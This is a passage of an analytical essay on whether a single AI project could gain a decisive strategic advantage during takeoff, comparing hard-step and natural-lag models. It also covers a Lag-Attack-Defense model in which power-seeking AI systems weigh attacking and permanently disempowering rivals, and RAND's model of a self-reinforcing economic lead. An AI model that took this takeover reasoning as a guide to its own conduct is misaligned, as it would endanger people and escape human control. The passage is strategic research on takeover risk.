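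Kokotajlo accepted much of this, but suggested that a government could tax the growing economy and spend the money on a secret project. Another participant, Wei Dai, pointed out that a company can sell access to its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with search. AI companies now do the same with their models. This is a fairly good answer to the problem of funding, but it doesn't prevent competitors from distilling the models.

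In 2014, Christiano raised a related objection about size in a guest contribution to Grace's reading group. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. AI budgets have grown a great deal since then, and a project that spends $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase to produce the same amount. A participant replied that a project needn't outproduce the world if it could defeat the most important armies or steal what others produce. Christiano thought it more likely that others would seize a dominant company's assets by force. His objection is strongest against a private company acting alone, and much weaker against a state that already has an army and can raise taxes.

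### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo changed his mind for a different reason. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had been wrong to think a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably last. His simple model showed the leader's stock of private ideas growing, and he had wrongly inferred from this that the follower would stay at least as many years behind.

Suppose the leader has found 1,000 ideas and the follower 940, and each finds 10 more a month. The follower is six months behind. Then someone publishes a research tool, and both projects become ten times faster on the same day. The leader is still 60 ideas ahead, but the follower now finds 100 a month and reaches 1,000 in 18 days. To be six months ahead again, the leader would need a lead of 600 ideas.

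The result is quite different if a project speeds up only when it has found 1,000 ideas for itself. The leader reaches 1,000 now and starts finding 100 a month, while the follower continues at 10 a month for another six months. When the follower also speeds up to 100 a month, the gap has grown from 60 ideas to 600, but the follower is still six months behind, as with the two cars on the ramp.

Most real cases would fall between these extremes. If a fraction s of the extra speed reaches everyone immediately, the follower gets to 1,000 ideas after 60/(10 + 90s) months, and its lag stays at that length from then on.

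| Part of the speed-up that everyone gets at once | Lag afterwards | Leader's advantage in ideas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 600 |
| 10% | 3.2 months | 316 |
| 50% | 33 days | 109 |
| 90% | 20 days | 66 |
| All | 18 days | 60 |

If sharing gives the follower even a tenth of the extra speed, the follower finds 19 ideas a month instead of 10, which nearly halves its lag. The natural-lag model therefore works only if most of what makes research faster stays inside the project that discovered it, at least until the follower finds it independently.

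Kokotajlo's example is close to the fourth row. He supposes that the leader gets 10% of its new ideas from its own research and 90% from public discoveries, which he compares to a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader gets slightly further ahead in ideas, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. He says that when most progress is shared, keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as it would have been to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century.

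One reader asked whether a decisive advantage should depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and admitted that his model was "a bit janky". The question has merit, because 18 days at the new pace contain as much progress as six months did at the old pace. A leader whose lead shrinks from six months to 18 days therefore keeps its advantage in ability. But takeoff hasn't increased that advantage, and the natural-lag model depends on a large increase.

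Kokotajlo gave up one step of the argument, from having a lead at the start of takeoff to keeping a lead of the same length throughout. He still thought that a faster pace shortens the lead a project needs, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common. He was also comfortable predicting that a decisive advantage is "probably" more likely in an AI takeoff than it was in earlier periods of rapid growth.

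### Imitation as a headwind

Bostrom had already described how imitation slows the leader and helps those behind. A leader is also an attractive target for taxes, expropriation and antitrust laws. *Against racing to AGI* argues that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a follower can use the leader's models.

But Bostrom warns against assuming that the headwind gets stronger as the gap widens. Just as a cyclist who falls too far behind loses the shelter of the riders in front, a project that is too far behind may be unable to understand the leader's advances, or may lack the systems needed to apply them. A leader with a very large advantage might also stop leaks or sabotage its rivals' research. If Bostrom is right, imitation could keep projects close together for years and then stop helping one that fell too far behind.

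*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), instead assumes that a following AI power gains more from imitation the further it is behind the leader. In its model, imitation closes about a tenth of the capability gap each month. At the start, the follower is where the leader was six months earlier and gets 81% of its progress from imitation. If the leader stops, the follower still needs twelve months to catch up, because imitation slows as the gap shrinks. The six and twelve months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan got the 81% by fitting the model to them, so none of these numbers is a measurement.

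If the leader starts to accelerate, Gan's assumption implies that the growing gap speeds up the follower, which partly offsets the leader's gain. Under Bostrom's assumption, once the gap is large enough, the follower no longer gets help from the leader's progress, and the gap keeps growing. Gan's assumption seems more plausible while the projects use similar methods, as the leading AI companies do now. It is harder to defend if the follower lacks the computers to run what it copies, or is trying to understand research by an AI much more capable than its own.

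The speed of imitation also limits how long a lag can be. If rivals can copy and use any idea a year after the leader finds it, the leader can never be more than a year ahead. A leader that finds 5 ideas a month then has 60 that its rivals lack, and one that finds 50 a month has 600. A faster takeoff therefore increases the leader's advantage if copying still takes a year. If AI also makes copying ten times faster, the advantage falls back to 60 ideas.

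Commenters on Kokotajlo's original post disagreed about how quickly a follower could learn to use stolen code. One thought that in a takeoff 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution, a follower who stole the leader's source code wouldn't have time to learn to use it as skilfully as the leader. Another expected this learning to speed up roughly as much as research, because the follower could automate much of the testing and adjustment. Kokotajlo thought that leaks and spying would speed up less than AI research, but wasn't sure the difference would be enough to offset the effect of shared progress.

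A follower would gain more from stealing a finished system than from stealing ideas. Bostrom expects an AI project run by an AI to be good at keeping secrets, because it has no unhappy employees for a rival to hire or bribe. But he notes that software is especially easy to steal, since a thief could send it over a network or carry it out on a portable drive. *Against racing to AGI* argues that no project is likely to get far ahead in ability if well-funded attackers can always steal model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and are skilled enough to use and improve the model.

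### When progress becomes private

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives a partial answer to how much of today's progress is private. Over the period it covers, shared improvements in algorithms reduced the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.5, while differences between developers were as large as 61-fold. Because 61 is the largest difference and not a typical one, these figures can't be used to calculate what share of progress is private. But they do show that developers have useful methods that others haven't copied.

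The same study finds that extra computing power accounts for most of the advance at the frontier. This complicates calculations based on ideas alone, because a rival can't get computing power from published papers. RAND describes how a leader could spend its income from AI on more hardware, improve its models faster and earn still more, even if the underlying technology spreads fairly freely. The leader can therefore keep the benefits of progress to itself even when most of the ideas are public, and the lag then depends on how soon a rival can buy enough chips.

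*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with smaller budgets catch up with the frontier. It allows that proprietary advances could slow them considerably, but concludes that they still catch up in the long run as long as some progress across the field remains shared. That conclusion is useful for thinking about decades of ordinary progress, but a takeoff that lasts a year may be over before these developers catch up.

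The private share could also change a lot during takeoff. Grace noted in her reading group that before crossover, most of an AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. After crossover, an AI belonging to a single project does most of the work. Combined with Kokotajlo's correction, this suggests that a lag would shrink as shared progress accelerates before crossover, then stay about the same length. A six-month lag today could therefore shrink to a few weeks by the time it starts to matter most.

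Rivals may still share in the leader's progress after crossover. If the leader sells unrestricted access to its AI, rivals can use it for their own research and speed up at nearly the same time, even though they don't know how to build it. If the leader keeps its best system to itself, they have to wait until they can build their own. This decision could therefore matter as much as any technical difference between the projects. Commercial pressure favours selling, but a leader that wants a decisive advantage has a strong reason to hold back.

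The natural-lag model needs both a fast takeoff and mostly private progress. If ability doubles only every five years, a six-month lag puts the leader just 7% ahead, even if progress is private. The gap in ability also hardly grows when progress is fast but projects share almost all of it.

However, extremely fast progress can give the leader a large advantage even when the lag is very short. Suppose shared progress has cut the lag to 18 days by crossover, and each project then follows Bostrom's accelerating curve independently. When the leader's ability reaches a thousand times the crossover level, the follower's has reached about 41 times that level. The leader is then about 24 times as able as the follower, but the follower will reach the leader's current level in only 18 days.

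## Where the two models predict different things

A single imaginary race can represent both models. Five equally capable projects are working towards the start of takeoff, and each needs ten years on average to reach it. The numbers are illustrative.

Suppose the work is one step, which each project has a constant 10% chance a year of completing. As in the earlier example, the second project finishes two and a half years after the first on average. Now suppose the same ten years of work consists of 100 small, independent steps of about five weeks each. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out over so many steps, so the standard deviation of a project's finishing time falls from ten years to one. The first project finishes after almost nine years, and the second about eight months later.

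The hard-step model therefore describes races with few steps, while races with many steps produce natural lags. The average gap is still about 27 months with four equal steps and about 20 months with ten. Neither model predicts a tie. When there are many steps, the gap is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so it would take about 6,400 steps to reduce it to a month.

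Nobody knows how many steps remain for AI. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, classes up to nine breakthroughs as few and 10 to 100 as an intermediate number. It also cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell's list of four. For simplicity, it assumes that all the breakthroughs are of similar size, but the average gap between projects depends heavily on that assumption. If one step in the imaginary race takes half the expected time and 99 small ones share the other half, the average gap is about 15 months, and the large step causes nearly all of it. So a long list of remaining problems doesn't rule out the hard-step model.

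Economists have studied the one-step version as a patent race since the late 1970s. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) credits Loury, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz, with starting this literature. In their models, a firm that invests more can expect to make the discovery sooner, but the date is still random. A project that works twice as fast as each of its four rivals wins a third of the time. If the work instead consists of 100 small steps, and the same project needs five years on average while its rivals need ten, it wins almost every time. Money and talent are therefore much better predictors of the winner under the natural-lag model.

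The imaginary race leaves out what rivals learn from seeing someone succeed. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes an earlier two-stage model in which one firm's early success helps its opponent, who learns from it that the problem is fairly easy. If firms can hide their success, as they can in the paper's own model, the opponent gets this help only when the other firm succeeds soon after the race begins.

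### Comparing the lead with the length of takeoff

The table gives the chance that the leader completes its takeoff before any rival begins one. In the column for copying, each rival needs six months on average to copy the single step, as in the earlier example. In the last column, 90 of the 100 steps become available to everyone as soon as one project completes them, and each project has to do the other ten itself. Those ten could be secrets or ordinary work such as raising money, building a data centre and training a model.

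| | One step, no copying | One step, with copying | 100 steps, none shared | 100 steps, 90 shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead | 30 months | 6 weeks | 8 months | 2 months |
| Takeoff of 1 month | 97% | 50% | 90% | 67% |
| Takeoff of 1 year | 67% | under 0.1% | 21% | under 0.1% |
| Takeoff of 5 years | 14% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The models make mostly similar predictions for very short and very long takeoffs. If takeoff lasts a month, a single winner is likely under either model, though the chance is about even if rivals can quickly copy a hard step. If takeoff lasts five years, several projects will probably go through it together. The predictions differ most clearly for a one-year takeoff in which rivals can't copy anything. The chance of a single winner is then 67% with one hard step and 21% with many small ones.

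This test is demanding because the leader might not need to finish before its rivals start. In Bostrom's one-year example, the leader only had to finish before the follower reached crossover, which required a lead of three months. The chance of a lead that long is 90% with one step and 72% with 100 unshared steps, so the two models' predictions are much closer under Bostrom's test.

In the last column, the leader has a two-in-three chance of going through a one-month takeoff alone, even though no project has a secret or makes a jump and all projects share 90% of the steps. Nothing in the hard-step model would lead us to expect this. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says that one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity. This race is a counterexample if a month alone at the front is enough to gain that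 advantage.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as finding it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion. *Against racing to AGI* describes an opposing view, that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones. On this view, a project that finished takeoff a month early might not have time to build enough of them.

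*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* comes close to the hard-step model when it says that a discontinuity makes a single leader highly likely, because one project will presumably reach it first. But if there is only one hard step, rivals can copy it, and takeoff lasts a year, the first project to make the step almost never finishes its takeoff before a rival starts one.

The figures for natural lags also assume an average lag of eight months even when takeoff lasts only one month, which favours a single winner. If every project became ten times faster shortly before takeoff, the average lag would shrink to about 24 days, and the leader's chance of going through a one-month takeoff alone would fall from 90% to about 28%.

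Hanson made a similar point in his 2014 review of *Superintelligence* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He accepted that better software might make it easier to write more software, but asked why this would help one project much more than everyone else. Under the natural-lag model, the best reply is that a leader can keep its best AI for its own research.

### What to look for

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky describes the Monday–Tuesday game. Suppose mobile phones work by radio waves on Monday and by magic on Tuesday. Someone who firmly believes the radio explanation should be able to name something that would look different on the two days. The table applies this exercise to the two models.

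| | If hard steps decide who leads | If natural lags decide who leads |
|---|---|---|
| How long rivals take to match an advance | Varies widely, from weeks to many years | Mostly close to a typical delay |
| The leader's results | Jump well above the earlier trend | Stay on the trend, some months ahead of rivals |
| How rivals catch up | Make little headway until they copy the method or happen to find it | Get there by their own work at about the expected time |
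| Changes of leader | A project far behind can suddenly take the lead | Projects swap places only when they are close |
| Source of the lead | An idea that rivals with equal computing power lack | An earlier start, more computing power or many small gains |
| The lag when the whole field speeds up | Stays long for any rival without the idea | Shrinks to the extent that projects share progress |

In the imaginary race, the middle half of projects would finish in 3 to 14 years if there were a single step, and in 9.3 to 10.7 years if there were 100. So the variation in replication times is more informative than the average, but it is easy to measure badly. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* finds that another developer had a better model than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, after seven months, while the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3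 came after 23 months. Both are reasonable measures of how long it took others to catch up.

An advance can also go unmatched because nobody else was trying. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* concludes that scientists often make the same discovery independently when they can tell in advance that it will be important. If an idea seems important only in retrospect, decades may pass before anyone else discovers it. AI developers now have strong reasons to pursue anything that looks promising, so the most plausible hard step is one that doesn't look promising until somebody has done it.

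Whether the leader jumps above the trend depends on what we measure. AI Impacts imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets go slightly faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The speed of the best gun might then jump, while the value a buyer gets for each dollar hardly changes. A jump that required enormous spending is weaker evidence for a hard step than a cheap jump, since a rival with enough money might have made it too.

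A change of leader helps distinguish the two models only if the previous lead was large. Suppose one project has ten small steps left and another has 20, so the second is a year behind and has about a 3% chance of finishing first. If it is only two steps behind, the chance is 33%, so close rivals will often change places even without a hard step. If everything depends on one hard step that neither has completed, the chance is 50%, regardless of their earlier progress.

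It is also hard to tell whether a lead comes from an idea or from computing power. Hanson worked in AI for nine years and never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. He thinks most good software ideas have to wait for cheap enough hardware. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* supports this view by finding that computing power is important at the frontier, but its main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If the move to reasoning was a hard step, that analysis would miss it.

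The last row of the table follows from Kokotajlo's correction to his own argument. In the comments on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he proposed a historical test of a related claim, that faster progress shortens the lead, in years, needed to dominate. He would like to see data showing that this lead shrank as the world produced more ideas each year. Such data would support the natural-lag model, but a hard step could still decide who gets the lead.

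The most ambiguous case is when rivals catch up by copying. If they were stuck for a long time and then caught up within weeks of a leak, the step was probably hard to discover but was easy to copy. That is evidence that hard steps exist, but also that they don't give anyone a lasting lead.

### How much two observations should change one's mind

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the probability of three rivals matching a major advance within six months is 0.2 if hard steps usually decide who leads, and 0.7 if natural lags do. Seeing this happen would then favour the lag model by 3.5 to 1. Someone who started from even odds would now give the hard-step model a probability of 22%.

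Suppose a different advance then goes unmatched for two years, although rivals have as much computing power as the leader. If this has a probability of 0.4 under hard steps and 0.05 under lags, it favours hard steps by 8 to 1. If the two observations are independent, together they favour hard steps by 8/3.5, or about 2.3 to 1. Someone who started at 50% on the hard-step model would now give it 70%, and someone who started at 10% would give it 20%.

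The unmatched advance shifts the estimate so much because it would be very unlikely under natural lags. But people tend to notice unusual cases and forget ordinary ones. If someone looked through 20 advances to find one that went unmatched, we should compare how likely each model made at least one such case. Under lags, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and under hard steps it is almost certain. The evidence for hard steps is then only about 1.6 to 1 instead of 8 to 1, so how someone found the example matters more here than the example itself. Combined with the first observation, this evidence leaves the hard-step model at 31%.

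Hanson made a similar argument about AlphaGo Zero, a program that became extremely strong at Go without using human knowledge of the game. Yudkowsky saw it as strong evidence for his view. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that one large jump should barely change our estimate of how often such jumps happen, just as one large earthquake should barely change our estimate for earthquakes. Two large jumps in a row would be stronger evidence. This is a good reason to count the advances that rivals matched quickly as well as the famous exceptions.

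The calculation also treats the two models as mutually exclusive, though both causes could operate. Ordinary lags might explain nearly every lead before takeoff begins, while a hard step might still produce the last one. In that case, evidence about typical advances would be only indirect evidence about the most important one.

### Smooth progress does not rule out a hard step ahead

A long period of steady progress is evidence against the hard-step model, but weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the natural-lag model predicts ten smooth years with certainty, while a version of the hard-step model gives a 10% chance each year that someone completes the step. Under the hard-step model, the probability of ten years without a jump is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If we initially thought the two models equally likely, those ten years would lower the hard-step model's probability from 50% to 26%.

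Bostrom's key-insight case is different because the insight has little effect until the other parts are ready. If that makes the chance of a jump only 1% a year for now, ten smooth years have a 90% probability even if a hard step lies ahead. Observing those ten years would then lower the probability of the hard-step model only from 50% to 47%.

A commenter on Hanson's post gives the atomic bomb as an example. Many separate improvements went into the first bomb, and none alone produced a nuclear explosion, so a graph of the largest nuclear yield would have stayed at zero until the first bomb worked. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives a possible future example, emulating a whole human brain on a computer. A project 99% of the way there would presumably have far less than 99% of the finished system's abilities.

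A smooth graph of AI performance might hide a large change in what AI can do. In a hypothetical example from the same work, a language model improves from 99% to 99.9% on a test, exactly as predicted from the trend. The weaker model can do little more than write news articles, while the stronger one can plan a year ahead and run a company. Researchers might not learn how test scores translate into such abilities until they were much closer to building the stronger model.

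Outsiders also mainly see the systems that developers release. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that rapid gains could happen inside laboratories before deployment. If a project completed a hard step but did not release its best system, its public releases might follow the old trend for some time.

None of this is evidence that a hard step exists. Someone could defend the hard-step model after any amount of smooth progress by saying that the step is still to come. Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about Hanson, asking "what changes your mind short of the world actually ending". The history of other technologies is a better test than AI's own smooth progress, because many of those technologies are fully developed and any hard last step would already be in the record.

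## Formal models of when a lead becomes decisive

A hard technical step or an ordinary lag can put one project ahead, but to dominate its rivals, it has to act against them before they can protect themselves. Formal models are attempts to work out when a leader has enough time, or a large enough economic advantage, to do this.

### A race between attack and defence

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's Lag-Attack-Defense model, one of two power-seeking AI systems starts its takeoff before the other. An attack is anything that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence. Once a system has finished its defence, no attack on it can succeed. The model specifies only how long attacks and defences take, not what they consist of.

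Suppose the leader has just finished its takeoff. Its attack comes after the attack time. The follower finishes its own takeoff one lag later and then needs the defence time to protect itself. The leader therefore prevails if

attack time < lag + defence time

If attack and defence take equally long, any lag at all is enough for the leader to win.

This condition does not depend on what causes the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect lags to be shorter when more projects compete, and longer if ability grows in unpredictable jumps. In the earlier race between five projects, an attack that takes a year longer than a defence has the same effect as a one-year takeoff. If rivals can't copy anything, the leader is much more likely to prevail with one hard step than with 100 small ones.

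Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two numerical cases, in which each time follows a bell curve. In the first, the average lag is 60 days (the choice of unit doesn't matter), an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3 days, and the leader is almost certain to win. In the second, the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3 days, and the leader's chance of winning is about 0.3%.

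The second result is easy to check by hand. The leader wins if lag plus defence time minus attack time is greater than zero. This quantity averages 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days. The standard deviations are 3 days for the lag, 3 for the attack and 1 for the defence. If the three times vary independently, the combined standard deviation is √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4 days. Zero is then about 2.75 standard deviations above the average, which gives the leader about a 0.3% chance of winning if the quantity follows a bell curve.

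The result is so extreme partly because a standard deviation of 3 days assumes we know the lag quite precisely. With a standard deviation of 9 days, the leader's chance would rise to about 10%. The model shows which quantities matter, and that cutting attack time by a day helps the leader as much as adding a day to the lag. It doesn't provide values for those quantities, and nobody has measured attack or defence times because the AI systems involved don't exist yet.

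A rougher method needs less information but gives only a lower bound on the leader's chance of winning. The leader is sure to win if an attack takes less time than the lag alone, or less time than a defence alone. Someone who expects lags of months and attacks that take days might think there is a 92% chance that at least one of these conditions holds. The leader's chance of winning would then be at least 92%, because the leader might also win in some of the remaining cases.

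Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think both conditions are fairly likely. Part of their argument comes from computer security. If a system has 100 weaknesses and each side has time to find one at random, the defender has only a 1% chance of fixing the one the attacker found. But a defender with enough resources can find nearly all of them, so heavier investment by both sides may favour defence. Advanced AI would make such investment much cheaper, so the current balance between attack and defence may be a poor guide to the future one.

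### Why takeoff time cancels out

The model's most surprising result is that the length of takeoff doesn't affect whether the leader's attack comes before the follower's defence. Takeoff begins when an AI system first exists and ends when it is free to act and able to plan an attack or a defence. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader's attack comes after takeoff time + attack time, and the follower's defence comes after lag + takeoff time + defence time. Both totals include takeoff time, so it cancels out.

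Suppose the follower lags the leader by two months, an attack takes three months and a defence takes two. The leader's attack then comes one month before the follower's defence, whether takeoff lasts a week or ten years.

This seems to contradict Bostrom, who compares the lag with the length of takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do disagree with him about the shape of takeoff. Bostrom thinks a takeoff that starts slowly and then speeds up favours the leader, while in their model the shape makes no difference, because they assume that a finished defence works however capable the attacker is. They acknowledge that the shape would matter if success depended on relative ability.

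Economists who study conflict often assume that each side's chance of winning depends on its resources compared with the other side's. In a simple version, a side with twice its rival's resources wins two times out of three. If the resource is ability, a project with a three-month lead wins 59% of the time when ability doubles every six months, and 89% of the time when it doubles every month. Other versions use the difference in resources instead of the ratio. In those, the leader becomes more likely to win over time even under steady exponential growth, because the absolute difference keeps growing.

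The cancellation also requires both takeoffs to be equally long. A follower that copies the leader's methods might need less time. A 10% shorter takeoff saves the follower three days if the leader's takeoff lasts a month, and a year if it lasts ten years. In the example above, the leader had one month to spare, so this follower would finish its defence in time if the leader's takeoff lasted more than ten months. Long takeoffs can therefore favour followers if diffusion shortens the followers' own takeoffs.

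Speed can also matter by changing how long attacks and defences take. A system that is superintelligent by the end of its takeoff would probably need less time for either. The table applies this reduction to the averages in the second numerical case.

| | Leader's attack ready | Follower's defence ready | Who is first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original times | Day 30 | Day 18 | Follower |
| Attack and defence ten times faster | Day 3 | Day 15.3 | Leader |
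| Attack, defence and lag all ten times shorter | Day 3 | Day 1.8 | Follower |

A speed-up that shortens all three times equally does not change who wins. The leader benefits if attacks become faster while the lag stays the same. Which happens depends on how much progress the projects share, as in Kokotajlo's correction to his own argument.

### Whether the leader would attack

In the simple model, the leader attacks automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then consider systems that choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability.

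Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader, leaving its rival alone is worth 20, and a failed attack is worth 0. Attacking is the better choice if the chance of success is above 20%. If retaliation or lost trade makes a failed attack worth −100, the chance has to be above 60%. If a failed attack is no worse than leaving the rival alone, attacking is the better choice however small the chance of success.

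Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more than peace, so they think leaders would almost always attack unless failure carried a substantial penalty. They also expect followers to defend themselves almost regardless of the odds, because permanent defeat is much worse than wasting some effort.

A system may not know whether it is ahead. If it is behind, its attack works only if its attack time plus the lag is shorter than its rival's defence time, which is much harder to achieve. Suppose a system thinks its attack has a 90% chance of success if it leads and no chance otherwise, but is only 50% sure that it leads. Its chance of success is then 45%, so given the heavy penalty for failure, it shouldn't attack. The risk that its rival will attack first also makes defence more attractive. Secrecy about who is ahead could therefore make a single winner less likely, even though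 secrecy about methods helps the leader keep its lead.

Extra rivals make a decisive victory harder because the leader has to defeat all of them. If it has an independent 90% chance against each, its chance of defeating them all is 66% with four rivals and 35% with ten. This calculation exaggerates the effect, since an attack that works quickly on one rival may work quickly on the others too, and rivals further behind are easier to beat. But the leader also has to divide its resources between more attacks, while each rival has to defend against more potential attackers.

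The model assumes that the systems can't make reliable bargains. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein base this assumption on the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why rational states fight wars. Each side has reasons to misrepresent its strength, and the leader might still gain by attacking after the follower has made concessions. If the leader could commit to a bargain, it might gain enough from trade to leave its rivals alone.

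### Coalitions and the rest of the world

A common objection to the idea of a single winner is that the trailing projects would form a coalition, share their research with each other and withhold it from the leader.

In his 2019 post and the discussion of it, Kokotajlo replied that a coalition would struggle to share AI research, because he expected progress to depend heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. He also thought a large coalition would leak its discoveries to the leader. He added that the world's second to tenth most powerful states could gang up on the most powerful one, but usually don't. He expected two or three alliances of almost equal strength.

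By predicting this, Kokotajlo concedes much of the objection, because several alliances of almost equal strength are a multipolar outcome. He also replied that a successful coalition is just another project, which might gain a decisive strategic advantage itself. He was less comfortable saying this of the entire world economy, which includes almost everyone, but he expected a few people to control even a broad coalition of AI projects. Christiano expected a coalition to look much like the world economy, in which case it would be misleading to call the coalition's success a victory for one project.

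Followers might not need to share their most advanced research. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, they could survive by sharing defences, which would shorten the defence time for all of them. Leaks would be less harmful to a coalition that shared defences, because a good defence might still work after the leader learned about it.

The other objection, which Christiano raised in 2014, is that a leader would have to outgrow the whole world. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that Kokotajlo's figure of a 30-year lead was based on large countries, which need to grow much less than an AI project does.

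Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor measure of how close anyone is to taking over. By his rough estimate, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income and population, yet ruled it three years later. This is a good counterexample to the idea that a conqueror must first outproduce everyone else. But coalitions still mattered a great deal, because many thousands of local allies helped Cortés.

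### Companies and states

Christiano thinks a major state could pull decisively ahead but a company could not, mainly because of size. If a project needs more computing power than everyone else combined, and computing power is a large part of the economy by then, the project must already account for a large share of the world's spending. Christiano would call such a project a coalition of states. Kokotajlo meant only that the leader would have more computing power than any other single project.

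Kokotajlo's more interesting reply, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, is that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism rather than war, with the help of advanced technology and perhaps "some skullduggery".

A company that captured a state would get the army and tax revenue it lacked. But the relevant lag would then be between that state and other major powers. A company two months ahead of its nearest domestic competitor might be two years ahead of any foreign project, or only three months ahead. The company would also have to capture the government before the government took control of the company.

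Christiano's distinction is therefore reasonable for a company that stays a company. It is weaker if governments depend on AI companies for their security, because control could then change hands regardless of which side is larger.

### When an economic lead feeds on itself

Recent work on states examines whether the leading one could come to dominate economically. RAND defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself so strongly that, barring a large outside shock, the follower can't restore the balance in time. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it doesn't imply that the leader could force others to obey.

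RAND's model has two economic blocs. The leader may be ahead in the quality of its AI, in how widely its economy uses AI, and in computing hardware. Diffusion and imitation shrink these gaps, while three feedback loops can make them grow:

- Better AI helps its owner build still better AI.
- Better AI spreads more widely through the economy, and experience from using it leads to further improvements.
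- Extra income pays for more hardware, as described earlier.

In the second loop, the gaps in quality and use each increase the other. Suppose hardware is plentiful and each gap would shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year without this feedback. (RAND measures gaps on a logarithmic scale, so doubling the gap turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one.) If each gap increases the other at a rate of 0.1 a year, a twofold lead in both falls to about 1.4-fold after seven years. If that rate is 0.3, the lead becomes fourfold after seven years and about sixteenfold after fourteen. In general, the lead grows if the product of the two feedback rates exceeds the product of the two rates of shrinking.

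So a lead can compound without a hard step and without AI that directly improves itself. RAND's result is closer to the natural-lag model, but it doesn't depend on keeping methods secret. The third loop can work even when hardware is scarce. A shortage limits the leader at first, but the leader can afford to buy more of the available supply, and the shortage then holds the follower back. RAND notes in a summary of the work that two countries' AI can become equally capable while their economies move further apart.

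RAND ran 4,000 simulations with parameter values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about half of them, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the feedback was too weak to sustain a lead, and the blocs tended back towards parity. In the rest, the lead reinforced itself but did not reach 100 times within 20 years.

These shares aren't real-world probabilities, because they depend heavily on one uncertain number, the rate at which a lead in AI quality grows or shrinks on its own. The model's equations make the lead reinforce itself whenever this rate is positive. The other loops produced just 4% of the hundredfold gaps. RAND drew the rate evenly from −0.3 to 0.5 a year, so it was positive in about five eighths of the simulations. RAND based the upper limit on estimates of how much automated research might speed up software progress,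 and on assumptions about how much of the gain would stay with the leader. If the upper limit were 0.1, the rate would be positive in only a quarter of the simulations.

RAND also varied how long the leader's initial advantage lasted. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the advantage from 3 to 24 months increased the share of simulations with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%, while the share that tended towards parity stayed close to 20%. In this model, the feedback determines whether a lead reinforces itself, and a longer head start mostly makes a self-reinforcing lead larger.

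The cause of the lead affects how well a follower can respond. RAND tested restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware that began once its income was five times the follower's. Medium-strength restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of cases where better AI did not directly speed up its own improvement, but in only 6% of cases where it did. The model leaves out alliances and military force, and assumes that the leader can keep its AI under control. RAND notes that if catching up gets easier as the gap widens, a growing lead would eventually level off, though it might still be very large.

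Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, by Tom Davidson, asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without aggression. As with capability gaps, a constant lag produces a growing economic lead only if growth keeps speeding up. Davidson considers a case in which the leader eventually produces more than 99% of world output. In Forethought's summary, a country could outgrow the world, but only if it was trying hard to do so.

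On the accelerating curve from the earlier discussion of lags, producing most of the world's output is much easier than producing nearly all of it. Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of world output, and everyone else follows the same curve a year behind. The leader overtakes the rest of the world combined six months before the date when the formula gives infinite output. It reaches 99% of world output only when a little over a day remains, and real growth would probably have run into physical limits before then.

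Davidson sets aside possible military intervention by other countries. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks even a small nation could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if others didn't attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo. Avoiding an attack or embargo may be the hardest condition to meet.

### Sabotage before the lead is decisive

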